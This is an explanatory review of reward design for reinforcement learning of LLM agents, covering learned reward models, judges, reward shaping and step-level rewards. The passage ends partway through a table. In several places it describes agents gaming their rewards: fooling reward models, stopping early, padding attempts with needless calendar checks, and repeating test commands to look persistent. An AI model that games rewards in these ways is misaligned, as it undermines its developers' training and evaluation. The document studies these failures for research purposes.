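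The reward model needed a lot of data and a long context. Shum and colleagues tested it by having an agent attempt each task in SWE-bench Verified 32 times and submitting the attempt with the highest score. Reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes did worse as the number of attempts grew, because a single failed attempt with too high a score can be chosen over all the successful ones. A version limited to 32,000 tokens could process only 12.5% of the trajectories, and the attempts it chose succeeded 67.4% of the time. With 256,000 tokens, the model could process all of them, and the success rate rose to 74.4%. The final model raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Max, the strongest agent tested, from 67.0% for a single attempt to 74.6%.

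### Equally good at picking, opposite results in training

Before building the final model, the team compared two smaller-scale versions, A and B. Using A to pick the best attempt raised the success rate by 4.7 points, and using B raised it by 4.5. When the team used the scores as training rewards, the policy trained on A's scores improved smoothly, but training on B's became unstable and collapsed.

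Picking the best of several attempts depends only on which one scores highest, but training uses every score. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task and two succeed. The scores in this table are invented, and the advantages follow the GRPO formula.

| True result | A's score | Advantage from A | B's score | Advantage from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.50 |
| Success | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.3 | −1.27 |
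| Failure | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.6 | +0.12 |
| Failure | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

Both models pick the first attempt, which is a success. But B's scores make the second success much less likely and one of the failures slightly more likely.

Shum and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring *AUC* and calibration error. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A's AUC was 0.095 higher, so B misordered about ten more of every hundred success-failure pairs. For calibration error, the team sorted attempts into ten bands by score, compared each band's average score with the share of its attempts that succeeded, and averaged the gaps. If attempts with scores around 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, the gap for that band is 0.3. A's calibration error was about a third of B's.

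A reward model can be very poorly calibrated and still be good at picking successful attempts. One reward model, trained on eight failures for every success, had a calibration error of 0.541, yet the attempts it picked from Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeded 70.6% of the time. Training on two successes for every failure reduced the error to 0.121 but raised the success rate of the picks only to 71.0%.

It's less clear which of the two measures explains the collapse, because A and B differed on both, and their training data also differed in the ratio of successes to failures, the agents and the task collections. A calibrated reward doesn't always give the same average update as the true result, although the paper argues that it does. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, and a reward model scores every attempt with its task's success rate. It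 is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.90, higher than the final model's 0.75 to 0.78. But all attempts at the same task get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

Group-relative training also cancels some calibration errors, such as halving every score. How well the reward model ranks attempts at the same task probably matters most, but Shum and colleagues calculated AUC across all tasks together. Their plots of 32 attempts at each of eight tasks provide some evidence about ranking within a task. A's scores clearly separated successes from failures, while B's scores for the two overlapped.

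### Four training runs

Each run in the main experiment started from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had already been trained on example trajectories. The policy made 16 attempts at each task and trained with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes advantages the same way. Each of the four runs used a different source of reward: tests alone, the final reward model alone, both together, or a badly calibrated reward model trained on only 5,000 examples.

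On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained on tests alone solved 51.8% of tasks in a single attempt, and the one trained on both rewards solved 54.8%. The policy trained on the reward model alone improved faster at first than the one trained on tests, but its later progress was weaker. Training with the badly calibrated reward model gave far worse results. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks.

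| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reward model | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Reward model alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Badly calibrated model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The reward model alone and the tests alone came out level. Their largest difference, on Terminal-Bench, corresponds to one task out of 80.

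The fast start makes sense because when all 16 attempts fail, the reward model can still rank them, while tests give the policy nothing to learn from. The reward model's mistakes probably matter more later in training. The paper attributes the slower progress to inaccurate scores but doesn't test this explanation.

Combining the rewards plausibly helps, but this is not certain. The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 tasks out of 500, and if the two results were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about three points. The combined reward also came first on the other four benchmarks, beating tests alone by 1.5 to 2.5 points, so the gain is unlikely to be an accident of one test set. However, all five results come from the same trained models, and the paper gives only one result per reward, so repeating the training could produce a different gap.

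The labels for the reward model's training data came from tests, and the reinforcement learning tasks came from two of the collections that had supplied those labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a reward model can work without tests. A project with no tests would be a harder case.

### Combining two rewards in one score

Shum and colleagues combine the test result with the learned score s, which lies between 0 and 1:

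- solved: reward = 1 + s
- finished but unsolved: reward = s
- unfinished: reward = s − 0.5

A solved task therefore earns between 1 and 2, and a finished failure between 0 and 1. The learned score ranks attempts within each class but can't lift a finished failure above a success. The two tie only if the learned score is exactly 1 for the failure and 0 for the success.

Unfinished attempts earn between −0.5 and 0.5, so their rewards overlap with those of finished failures. An unfinished attempt with a learned score of 0.8 earns 0.3, more than a finished failure with a score of 0.2. This may be reasonable if the agent ran out of steps close to a solution, but an agent can also sometimes earn more by leaving good work incomplete than by submitting a bad patch.

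*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and advises against weighted sums in which a learned score can make up for failed tests. It recommends making the learned score depend on the test result. For example, Posterior-GRPO rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code passes its tests. The table compares three ways of combining the same scores. The weighted sum is 0.3 times the test result (1 or 0) plus 0.7 times the learned score, s. The strict gate gives 1 + s to solved tasks and 0 to everything else.

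| Attempt | Learned score | Weighted sum | Shum and colleagues' formula | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 0.4 | 0.58 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Finished, unsolved | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Unfinished | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Finished, unsolved | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0 |

The weighted sum ranks a failed attempt first. The other two methods rank the successful attempt first, but they treat failures differently. With the strict gate, a group in which every attempt fails still provides no learning signal. With the formula in *SWE-RM*, such a group does provide a signal, which helps training if the reward model's scores reflect progress and harms it otherwise.

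The formula can also reinforce a failed attempt that ranks below a success, because training depends on an attempt's distance from the group average as well as its rank. Suppose 16 attempts all finish. One solves the task with a learned score of 0.1, for a total reward of 1.1. Another fails with a learned score of 0.95, and the other 14 fail with scores of 0. The success gets an advantage of +2.86 and the failure that scored 0.95 gets +2.42, so training reinforces them almost equally. If the reward came from tests alone, that failure's advantage would be negative.

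The opposite can happen when every attempt succeeds. If 15 solutions earn 1.9 and another earns 1.2, the last one gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a lone failure among 15 successes would get from tests alone. This penalty is desirable if the low score reflects clumsy work, but not if the reward model scored an unusual solution too low. A strict gate has this problem too, since it also adds the learned score to successes.

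Which method is best partly depends on the errors in the tests. A learned score on failures can recover some good patches if the tests wrongly reject many of them, but it mostly adds a way to reward wrong patches if the tests are sound. Shum and colleagues included this score, and their combined reward did well, but they didn't compare it with a strict gate or with other values for the constants 1 and −0.5.

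### Longer work and shorter work

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, report an apparent contrast between rewards from tests and rewards from a judge. For their OpenThoughts-Agent project, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on each of eight sets of tasks, using the same algorithm and settings each time, and studied two of the runs closely. One used programming-contest problems, rewritten as single Python functions with automatically generated unit tests. The other used freelance jobs with what the paper calls an LLM verifier.

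The policies changed in opposite directions. After training with unit tests, the agent took 32% more turns, made 31% more tool calls and more than doubled the length of its reasoning. After training with the LLM verifier, it took 11% fewer turns, made 8% fewer tool calls and shortened its reasoning by 42%. It also corrected itself less than half as often. The table shows success rates in per cent.

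| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Unit tests | LLM verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | 23.7 | 35.7 | 22.3 |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | 14.8 | 16.0 | 14.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Average | 15.1 | 21.7 | 15.3 |

Training with unit tests raised the average by 6.6 points, well above the two-point spread among three near-repeats of that run. Training with the LLM verifier barely changed the average, but that agent's success rate on a financial research benchmark rose from 17.3% to 22.4%, and shorter attempts seemed to help. Raoof and colleagues describe one attempt that took 113 turns and 55 tool calls before training, and 12 turns and 6 tool calls afterwards.

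Ranking the two rewards by their training curves would have given the opposite order. With the LLM verifier, the average reward rose steadily from 0.54 to 0.73. With unit tests, it rose only from 0.47 to 0.51, then fell to 0.14 as the agent spent so long reasoning that about 80% of its attempts timed out. The results in the table come from a version saved before this collapse.

The tasks changed along with the reward, so these results don't show that judges make agents work less. An agent may do better by persisting with a short function that narrowly fails its tests, but by getting to the point on a freelance job. The other six runs support this explanation. The best of them reached an average of 17.4. The run on SWE-smith, whose bug-fixing tasks also come with tests, reached only 15.1, so using tests was not enough to produce the large gain.

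Even the behaviour measurements seem to come from different tasks. Both runs started from the same model, but that model averaged 0.63 self-corrections per attempt in one comparison and 19.7 in the other. The first comparison used SWE-bench Verified, and the second probably used the financial benchmark.

It's also unclear whether the second reward was learned. The paper describes test-based pass-or-fail rewards for all eight runs but doesn't explain what the LLM verifier did. The verifier may have been a judge that read each attempt and gave a verdict, or it may have written tests that a program then ran, in which case both runs used environment rewards.

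### Tasks that come without a checker

Developers of web agents have often had to use learned rewards. *WEBSERV* (2025) describes how WebRL, an early example from 2024, built new training tasks from its agents' earlier attempts. These tasks suit the agent's current ability, but an automatically written instruction such as "find the cheapest refundable hotel near the station" has no checker.

WebRL therefore scored its attempts with an outcome reward model. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that WebRL trained this model on trajectories from the current policy. This addresses stale labels, because the training data keeps up with the agent's latest behaviour, including new ways of fooling the reward model. The survey still describes keeping judges reliable during long training as an open problem.

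ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 (2025), an agent that operates computers, phones and browsers, used different rewards for different tasks. In browser games, small scripts read the score, level or remaining lives. For questions with a known answer, a judge compared the agent's answer with the reference. General tasks on 690 websites had neither a script nor a reference answer, so UI-TARS-2 itself acted as the reward model after extra training for that role. Its input was the full text of each attempt and the last five screenshots.

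This reward model had an F1 score of 83.8 on 300 trajectories with human labels. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of true successes that a model accepts. For example, a model with 77% precision and 92% recall would get this score. The developers report that the model accepted failures as successes fairly often.

Reinforcement learning still raised the agent's success rate from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld. OSWorld scores attempts with scripts that inspect the computer, so the gain there was measured without the reward model. The developers also read rewarded attempts and found no substantial reward hacking.

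They suggest that false successes did little harm because a failed attempt can still contain many correct steps, which the reward reinforces. This may be part of the explanation, but the reward also reinforces whatever caused the failure. In two thirds of the judge errors that Sun and colleagues found in OSReward, the agent had stopped before finishing, and rewarding such an attempt makes stopping early more likely. During UI-TARS-2's training on general web tasks, the number of steps per attempt fell as the reward rose. Benchmark scores also improved, so most of this was probably real efficiency, but some of it could have been early stopping.

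UI-TARS-2 doesn't compare learned and environment rewards either, because its developers never trained two agents on the same tasks with different rewards. They used scripts to score agents on games and a reward model to score them on websites, then averaged the parameters of agents trained in different areas.

Later projects have continued to use judges for open-ended web tasks. *Weblica* (2026) uses GPT-4o, whose verdicts agreed with human evaluations 88% of the time. The judge first selects successful trajectories for the policy to imitate, then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. If the judge always accepts a certain type of failure, the policy can therefore learn it through imitation and then be rewarded for it during reinforcement learning.

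*WebGym* (2026) trains its policy only on attempts that the reward marks as successful. False successes are therefore more harmful than false failures, because the policy learns to imitate every step of a bad attempt, while rejecting a good attempt only loses a training example. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 26.2% to 42.9% on the project's own test tasks.

Hu and colleagues describe several ways to make judges stricter. ZeroGUI runs a judge several times on each attempt and counts the attempt as a success only if the judge accepts it every time. If a judge accepted 30% of failures and 90% of successes, and its errors were independent, requiring three unanimous votes would accept only 2.7% of failures but 73% of successes. Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. ProRe has an evaluator check the live environment after the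 agent has finished, for example by opening a settings page. SmartSnap trains the agent to collect screenshots as evidence while it works. Both methods give the judge better evidence, but the score still comes from a model.

Some web agents train on direct measures of success. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses only a binary reward for completing the task, and the agent learns from attempts it makes during training. *WEBSERV* points out that several of these agents can share one web server, so one agent's changes can interfere with another's attempt. *OpenWebRL* (2026) trains small models on live websites, where developers normally can't inspect the site's database or reset it between attempts.

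### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs the same starting model, tasks, algorithm and number of attempts for each reward. The tasks must have a verifier, or there would be nothing to compare the learned reward with. Developers must also use the same rule to choose which version of each policy to compare. For example, the run with unit tests in OpenThoughts-Agent would have looked much worse if the researchers had used its last version.

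The trained agents should be evaluated with a measure that is independent of both rewards. A policy trained on tests may learn to satisfy tests in particular, and a benchmark that also uses tests won't detect this. Such a benchmark also gives no credit for clearer code or fewer unnecessary changes, which a reward model might encourage. Similarly, a policy trained on a judge's verdicts has an advantage if another judge grades it. Human labels would be the safest measure, ideally from people who can inspect the final state of the environment.

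Masud and colleagues add that researchers should report, among other things, how well the learned reward agrees with the verifier's ranking, whether the two diverge during training, and how the result changes with the weights in a combined score.

Among the studies of multi-step agents, *SWE-RM* comes closest to meeting these requirements. It keeps the model, tasks and algorithm fixed, but it measures success with tests and reports only one result per reward. Plesner and colleagues and Arunkumar and colleagues also compared a judge with a program on the same tasks, and both groups found that a good judge did nearly as well as the program, but their models wrote single answers. Shani and colleagues' car-dealer experiment involved several turns, but its preferences came from the true prices.

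No such experiment exists yet for web and desktop tasks, even though many of them have verifiers. A developer could train one agent on the verifier's rewards and another on a judge's verdicts, then have people label attempts by both. At OSReward's 47 minutes per trajectory and $30 an hour, labelling 500 attempts by each agent would cost about $23,500. If both agents succeeded about half the time, the difference between their measured success rates would have a standard error of about three percentage points. Halving that error would require four times as many labels and cost about $94,000, and repeating the training runs would cost more.

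## How is credit given to single steps when only the end is scored?

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to move the design review. The first 30 are sound, step 31 deletes a guest's appointment, and the last nine cannot restore it. The verifier correctly gives the attempt 0. If three of eight attempts at the task succeeded, as in the earlier example, GRPO gives all 40 steps the same advantage of −0.77, including the 30 sound ones.

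Over many attempts this evens out, because sound steps turn up more often in successes. But it takes many more attempts when a step has little effect on the outcome. If checking one more calendar raises the success rate from 30% to 35%, it takes about 700 attempts with the check and 700 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. If a choice raises the success rate from 20% to 80%, it takes only about four attempts with it and four without.

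A learned model can estimate how much each step contributed to the final result. For example, a model trained on many finished attempts may learn that agents never recover from deleting an appointment, and so attribute most of the failure to step 31, where the deletion happened. A better verifier wouldn't add this information, since the final result is already scored correctly. A whole-trajectory score, such as the one in *SWE-RM*, can rank failed attempts but doesn't show which step contained the mistake.

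### A chance of success or a good step

Researchers use "process reward" for two quantities. One is a *value*, the probability that the policy will eventually succeed from a given point. Suppose the value is 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after step 30, 0.05 after step 31 and 0 at the end. The first 30 steps raised it by 0.3, step 31 lowered it by 0.75, and the remaining steps lowered it by 0.05.

The other quantity is a judgment of the step itself, such as whether a search query was sensible. This judgment can differ from the value. Opening the wrong event is a poor step, but it barely changes the value if the agent nearly always notices the mistake. A sensible search can have a low value if the policy usually misreads the results. The value also changes as the policy improves, while the judgment of the query can stay the same.

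If the agent received the value itself as a reward at every step, it would be rewarded for actions that achieve nothing, like the repeated calendar check described earlier. Rewarding only the change in value avoids this, and reinforcement learning researchers worked out why long before language-model agents existed.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards along the way is known as *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Moving from state s to state s′ earns a bonus of

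F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ at 1, the bonus is simply the rise in potential.

In the calendar task, the potential could be 0 at the start, 0.3 once the agent has opened the right event, 0.6 once it has checked every guest's calendar, and 0 when the attempt ends, however it ends.

| Step | Bonus | Reward if the attempt succeeds | Reward if it fails |
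|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right event | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Check the calendars | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Move the event and stop | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent gets extra reward early on, and the last step subtracts it. This happens on every route, because each potential along the way is added once and subtracted once. The extra reward therefore doesn't change any policy's average total or which policy is best.

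An ordinary step bonus has no such guarantee. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on the paper, uses a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at the goal. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle scores highest by going back and forth forever. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road fix this, because moving back now loses an extra 3 points and the round trip loses 2, as it did without any bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the problem in 1998. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards a goal but didn't punish it for heading away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

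Giving a bonus only once stops the agent from circling but can still distort its behaviour, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out. Suppose the calendar agent gets a permanent 0.2 the first time it opens the right event. If the search results already show everything it needs, opening the event is unnecessary, yet a success that includes this step scores 1.2 instead of 1. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that unless a bonus for moving between states has the potential form, it can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

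*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that when attempts have a finite length, every final state must have a potential of zero. Otherwise, an agent could give up after checking the calendars and keep its 0.6, which it would prefer to a move with an even chance of success, worth 0.5 on average. The guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, so a model can keep learning the potential.

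Shaping affects how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as initializing the agent's value estimates with the potential. The ideal potential is the value under the best policy. With this potential, a correct step gets an average reward of zero, and a mistake immediately gets a negative one.

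Shaping helps only when the training algorithm treats steps separately. If a developer adds up the bonuses in each attempt and gives GRPO the sum, the total reward for every attempt at the task shifts by the same constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group average.

### Values from repeated attempts

One way to obtain values is to count how often attempts succeed after a given action. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, built a method called AgentPRM on this:

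1. The policy makes thousands of attempts, with several at each task.
2. For each action in each state, a program averages the results of the attempts that took it. If five attempts opened the same cabinet at the same point and three succeeded, the action gets 0.6.
3. A second model, the scorer, learns to predict these averages.
4. The policy proposes actions, the scorer ranks them, and the policy trains with DPO to prefer the better ones.

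The cycle then repeats with the new policy. Choudhury tested it on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, using models with 3 billion parameters. Over three rounds, success on 134 unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and the third added only three tasks. The final policy reached 91.0% when the scorer also chose among 16 proposals at every turn.

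The scorer's estimates become less accurate as the policy changes, because they are based on what happened after the old policy's actions. In one run with a scorer trained on 10,000 attempts, success fell from 82% to 70% late in training while the scorer's ratings kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect this by training several scorers on different parts of the data, but all their ratings rose together. AgentPRM therefore penalises the policy for moving far from the previous round's version and retrains the scorer each round.

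More data helps as well. With 10,000 attempts, one policy's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury then mixed the scorer's targets equally with the advantage under an older policy, whose values came from 70,000 attempts. That advantage is the ordinary reward plus a shaping bonus that uses the older policy's value as its potential. Training became steady and the success rate reached 82%, although the older policy succeeded only 65% of the time.

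Counting works best when attempts often return to the same states, as in a small text game. If an action occurs in only one attempt, its average is that attempt's result, so all 30 sound steps before the mistake at step 31 get 0. The scorer can correct this only by matching those steps to similar ones in other attempts. GiGPO, another 2025 method, has no scorer and directly compares actions taken from identical states, so it depends even more on repeated states.

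A developer can create repeats by restarting from saved states, but this takes a lot of compute. Running eight continuations from each of a trajectory's 40 steps means 320 partial attempts averaging about 20 steps, or about 6,400 steps to assess one trajectory. The same compute would be enough for 160 complete new attempts. With only eight continuations, each value still has a standard error of about 0.18 when success and failure are equally likely.

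### Step rewards from ranked trajectories

The method iStar needs no continuations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second model alongside the policy, using pairs of successful and failed attempts and the summed DPO loss for whole trajectories. The reward for a step is then

step reward = β × log(action's probability under the second model / its probability under the previous policy)

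If β is 0.1 and the second model gives an action a probability of 0.3 where the policy gave it 0.2, the step's reward is 0.04. The second model trains on the policy's latest attempts at every update, so its rewards don't become outdated.

iStar compares each step reward with all the others in the group, and adds the resulting step advantage to the advantage from the final result:

advantage of a step = advantage of the attempt + α × step advantage

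If α is 0.5 in the failed attempt at −0.77, an early search with a step advantage of +0.5 gets a total of −0.52, and the deletion at step 31, with a step advantage of −2, gets −1.77. The search is still penalized, but much less than the deletion.

iStar adds Liu and colleagues' step rewards to the RLOO algorithm. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it succeeded on 86.5% of tasks on a simulated shopping site, compared with 77.4% for RLOO alone, 80.1% for GRPO and 84.1% for GiGPO. Each method was run three times, and the runs differ by several points, so iStar's lead over GiGPO may be due to chance. In a visual version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, iStar reached 91.7%, compared with 86.3% for RLOO. iStar matched RLOO's final shopping score in about half as many updates, but that count leaves out the computation needed to train the second model.

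Liu and colleagues also used iStar for social role-play, where GPT-4o scores how well an agent achieved its goal. On hard scenarios, scores rose by 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale. These are relative gains of about 2% and 7%, but Liu and colleagues report them as 14% and 48%.

The way step rewards entered training made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues added them to the final reward before computing advantages, success on the shopping site was 81.3%, compared with 89.1% for the full method in the same single-run test. Sokoban's own step rewards raised RLOO only from 85.9% to 87.5%, while iStar reached 93.0%. But the paper describes Sokoban's rewards as step penalties, and a penalty for every move does little to identify which move trapped the box.

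Better results don't prove that iStar divides reward correctly between steps. Many divisions fit the same ranking of trajectories, and an inaccurate one can still be useful. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that researchers still evaluate such methods mainly by whether whole attempts succeed.

### The same rewards in different places

In some tasks a program can score the intermediate turns, and the developer has to decide which steps to credit with those scores. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, tested this choice on an agent that searches Wikipedia once and then answers a question. The agent could earn 1 point for the right answer, 0.2 for a working search, and 0.5 if the search results contained the answer.

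With GRPO and only the final reward, the agent stopped searching and got nothing right. Adding the search rewards to the final reward raised its accuracy to 33%. Keeping the two kinds of reward separate, so that each search was compared with other searches, raised it to 50%.

Separate rewards for each turn let training reinforce one turn and discourage the next. Suppose an attempt contains a good search with an advantage of +1 and a wrong answer with an advantage of −1. Wei and colleagues add the advantages of later turns to each turn's own, so with no discount the search gets 1 − 1 = 0 and the answer gets −1. If the rewards are merged, both turns get the same number, and training either discourages the search or reinforces the wrong answer.

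This version of GRPO doesn't scale to long tasks, because it needs a new group of trajectories from every state it reaches. With groups of eight, two turns need eight trajectories, four turns need 512, and ten turns need 134 million. All trajectories must also have the same number of turns.

PPO avoids this because its extra model already predicts the expected reward, or value, at every point. Wei and colleagues used PPO to train agents that search several times, with the open model gpt-oss-120b judging each turn. With PPO already estimating values, the turn rewards raised average accuracy on seven sets of questions only slightly, from 43.2% with the final reward alone to 44.7%. They also made training more stable and increased the share of answers in the right format from 90% to nearly all.

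Judging turns in isolation lowered accuracy. When Wei and colleagues split each attempt into separate training examples, one per turn, the policy earned high turn rewards but answered only 29.3% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when they split the attempts but used only the final reward. A search that looks good to a judge helps little if the agent can't use the results, and in this set-up nothing that happened later could lower the search's reward.

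### Comparing tools before calling them

Values can also guide the agent while it is working. In a pilot study, *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 95% of failed attempts could not be recovered by going back one step, and 76% could not be recovered by going back four. At 49% of the points studied where the model had a choice of tools, the tool it ranked higher had a lower success rate than an alternative.

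Their method, CITA, trains a model to estimate the chance of success after each possible tool call. A log shows only what followed the call the agent made, so CITA builds comparisons from three sources:

- Logs of similar situations in which agents chose different tools, with the success rate for each tool.
- A simulator that multiplies made-up success rates along a chain of tools. Two tools at 0.9 and 0.8 with a link of 0.95 between them give 0.68.
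- A language model that imagines how the task would continue after each choice and judges whether it would succeed.

The model learns the value of each of the two calls and the difference in value between them. During training and use, the policy proposes several calls, and CITA makes the one whose estimated value, weighted by the model's confidence, is highest.

CITA completed an average of 49.7% of tasks across three benchmarks and two small language models. The average fell to 44.4% when Li and colleagues removed the value estimates from the training reward, and to 43.7% when they stopped using the estimates to choose calls in training. GPT-4o judged whether each task was complete, so the figures may include false successes.

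Removing the simulator lowered the result the most, to 38.6%. This is surprising because the simulator contains very little information about which tools work. It draws every tool's success rate around the same overall average and bases each link between tools on how often one followed the other in the logs. The model probably learns from it mostly which sequences are common.

Despite the name "step-level comparative rewards", CITA's training reward still leads GRPO to give every step in an attempt the same advantage, because CITA averages the estimated values over the attempt and adds the average to the final reward. Harmless steps can also raise this average, since it uses values instead of changes in value. Suppose the first 30 steps of the failed attempt have a value of 0.7 and the last ten have a value of 0.05. The average is 0.54, but adding twenty needless calendar checks at 0.8 before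 the mistake would raise it to 0.63. The rest of CITA's reward compares the agent's tools with a reference solution, which may limit such padding.

### Penalties for empty steps

Padding did appear in the experiments for *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026). The paper trained coding and command-line agents with rewards at three levels. Tests score the final result as 1 or −1. Before starting, the agent writes a plan with stages such as reproducing a bug and fixing it. A language model translates the plan into conditions in the proof language Lean 4. Each stage earns 1 if its final conditions hold and −1 if they don't. Code checks some of the conditions and a judge checks the rest.

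The judge made the stage rewards easy to exploit. If a stage called for repeated attempts at a fix, the agent could run the same test several times and look persistent. At the third level, a program therefore checks every step against six rules and can only take reward away. It penalises:

- running the same command a third time in a row
- commands that do nothing, such as a pause
- commands that only print fixed text
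- scripts that only print fixed text
- turns without any action before the end
- repeating a command within a stage when nothing has changed

Since following these rules earns nothing, the agent can't collect reward by taking extra steps that obey them. The three levels combine as follows:

| | Stage passed | Stage failed | Step breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Task not solved | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

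Training compares each step with steps from the same stage in other attempts. In a 30-update test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the agent solved 56.0% of SWE-bench Verified when trained with the penalties and 49.4% when trained without them. The agent trained without penalties repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training, and it filled its context with printed text and by rereading the same files. The penalties almost eliminated this behaviour.

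Lean can check that conditions fit together but not whether the language model interpreted the plan correctly. Wang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 review the labels for 1,200 attempts, and it found errors in 8.0% of the conditions, 6.2% of the assignments of steps to stages, and 4.8% of the stage verdicts. The labelling also takes a lot of work, because language models had to translate the plan and sort the steps for every attempt, and the main 9-billion-parameter run made roughly 164,000 attempts (1,024 in each of 160 updates).

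Giving stage rewards a small weight in failed attempts protects less against wrong stage verdicts than it seems to, because GRPO magnifies small reward differences when every attempt in a group fails. A wrong stage verdict can then have as much influence as a wrong test result would in a group where some attempts succeed and others fail.

### When the final score is enough

Lean4AgenticRL uses its stage rewards and penalties only when none of the attempts in a group succeed or at least 75% do. In all other groups, every step gets the final result. This division is sensible because a group with a fair number of both successes and failures already provides a strong signal, and intermediate rewards would mainly add errors.

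The short comparison runs suggest that the extra rewards are worthwhile in the remaining groups. With final results alone, the coding agent improved for about 15 updates, then fell back near its starting level by update 20, while Lean4AgenticRL kept improving for all 30. Over full training, the 9-billion-parameter model rose from 44.0% to 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but no equally long run used final results alone.

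Plain outcome rewards have also worked well on fairly long tasks. LOOP trained its AppWorld agent with only these rewards, and the agent still learned to read documentation before acting. Learning from outcomes alone is easier when attempts take little compute and a few decisions determine the result, as with the choice that raises success from 20% to 80%. The 6,400 steps needed to assess one trajectory by restarting it are then better used for 160 new attempts. But if the agent almost never succeeds, those attempts may all score 0, leaving it only some estimate of progress to learn from.

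## What do agents need to learn that an environment cannot score?

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to open a YouTube link in the Edge browser. In one attempt, the agent accepts the default settings and opens the video. In another, it switches to private browsing and refuses tracking first. A verifier that checks only whether the video is open gives both attempts a reward of 1. If all the attempts in a group differ only in this way, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing about which behavior the user would prefer.

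Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of such pairs in *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*. Eight annotators carried out 151 phone tasks, including shopping, payments and backups, once as a *privacy-first* user, who might refuse optional permissions and log out afterwards, and once as a *utility-first* user, who accepts more exposure to finish the task with less effort. The 302 trajectories have about 27 steps each.

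The work took about 320 hours, or a little over two hours per pair. The label follows from the role the annotator was playing, so nobody had to choose the better attempt. The label also depends on the user described in the prompt. The privacy-first trajectory is preferred for a privacy-first user and rejected for a utility-first one, so a reward model without information about the user couldn't fit both labels.

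### Training on the difference

Lin and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate the trajectories, then trained it on the pairs. The two trajectories in a pair often differ in length, so the researchers lined up their steps and filled the gaps in the shorter one with a "no action" placeholder. Step-by-step DPO gives these placeholders and routine taps as much weight as the decision to refuse a permission.

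Their method, TIPO, multiplies DPO's comparison at each step by a weight:

weight = ((winner's step score − loser's step score) / largest possible difference)^γ

The fraction is limited to between 0 and 1, and γ controls how strongly training concentrates on the most important steps. The step scores come from written rules about which actions reflect the user's preference, and a language model helps match actions that are worded differently. If refusing location access scores 2, granting it scores −2 and the largest possible difference is 4, the weight is 1. Two identical taps on a search bar get a weight of 0, so they have no effect on training. TIPO also ignores every position where the winner's step is a placeholder.

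The table's second column shows how much of the behaviour suited to each user appeared in the agent's attempts, relative to the annotators'. The third column shows the same for behaviour suited to the opposite user. The last column gives the percentage of tasks in which changing the user produced clearly different attempts.

| Training | Suitable behaviour | Unsuitable behaviour | Clearly different attempts |
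|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 83.7 | 48.1 |
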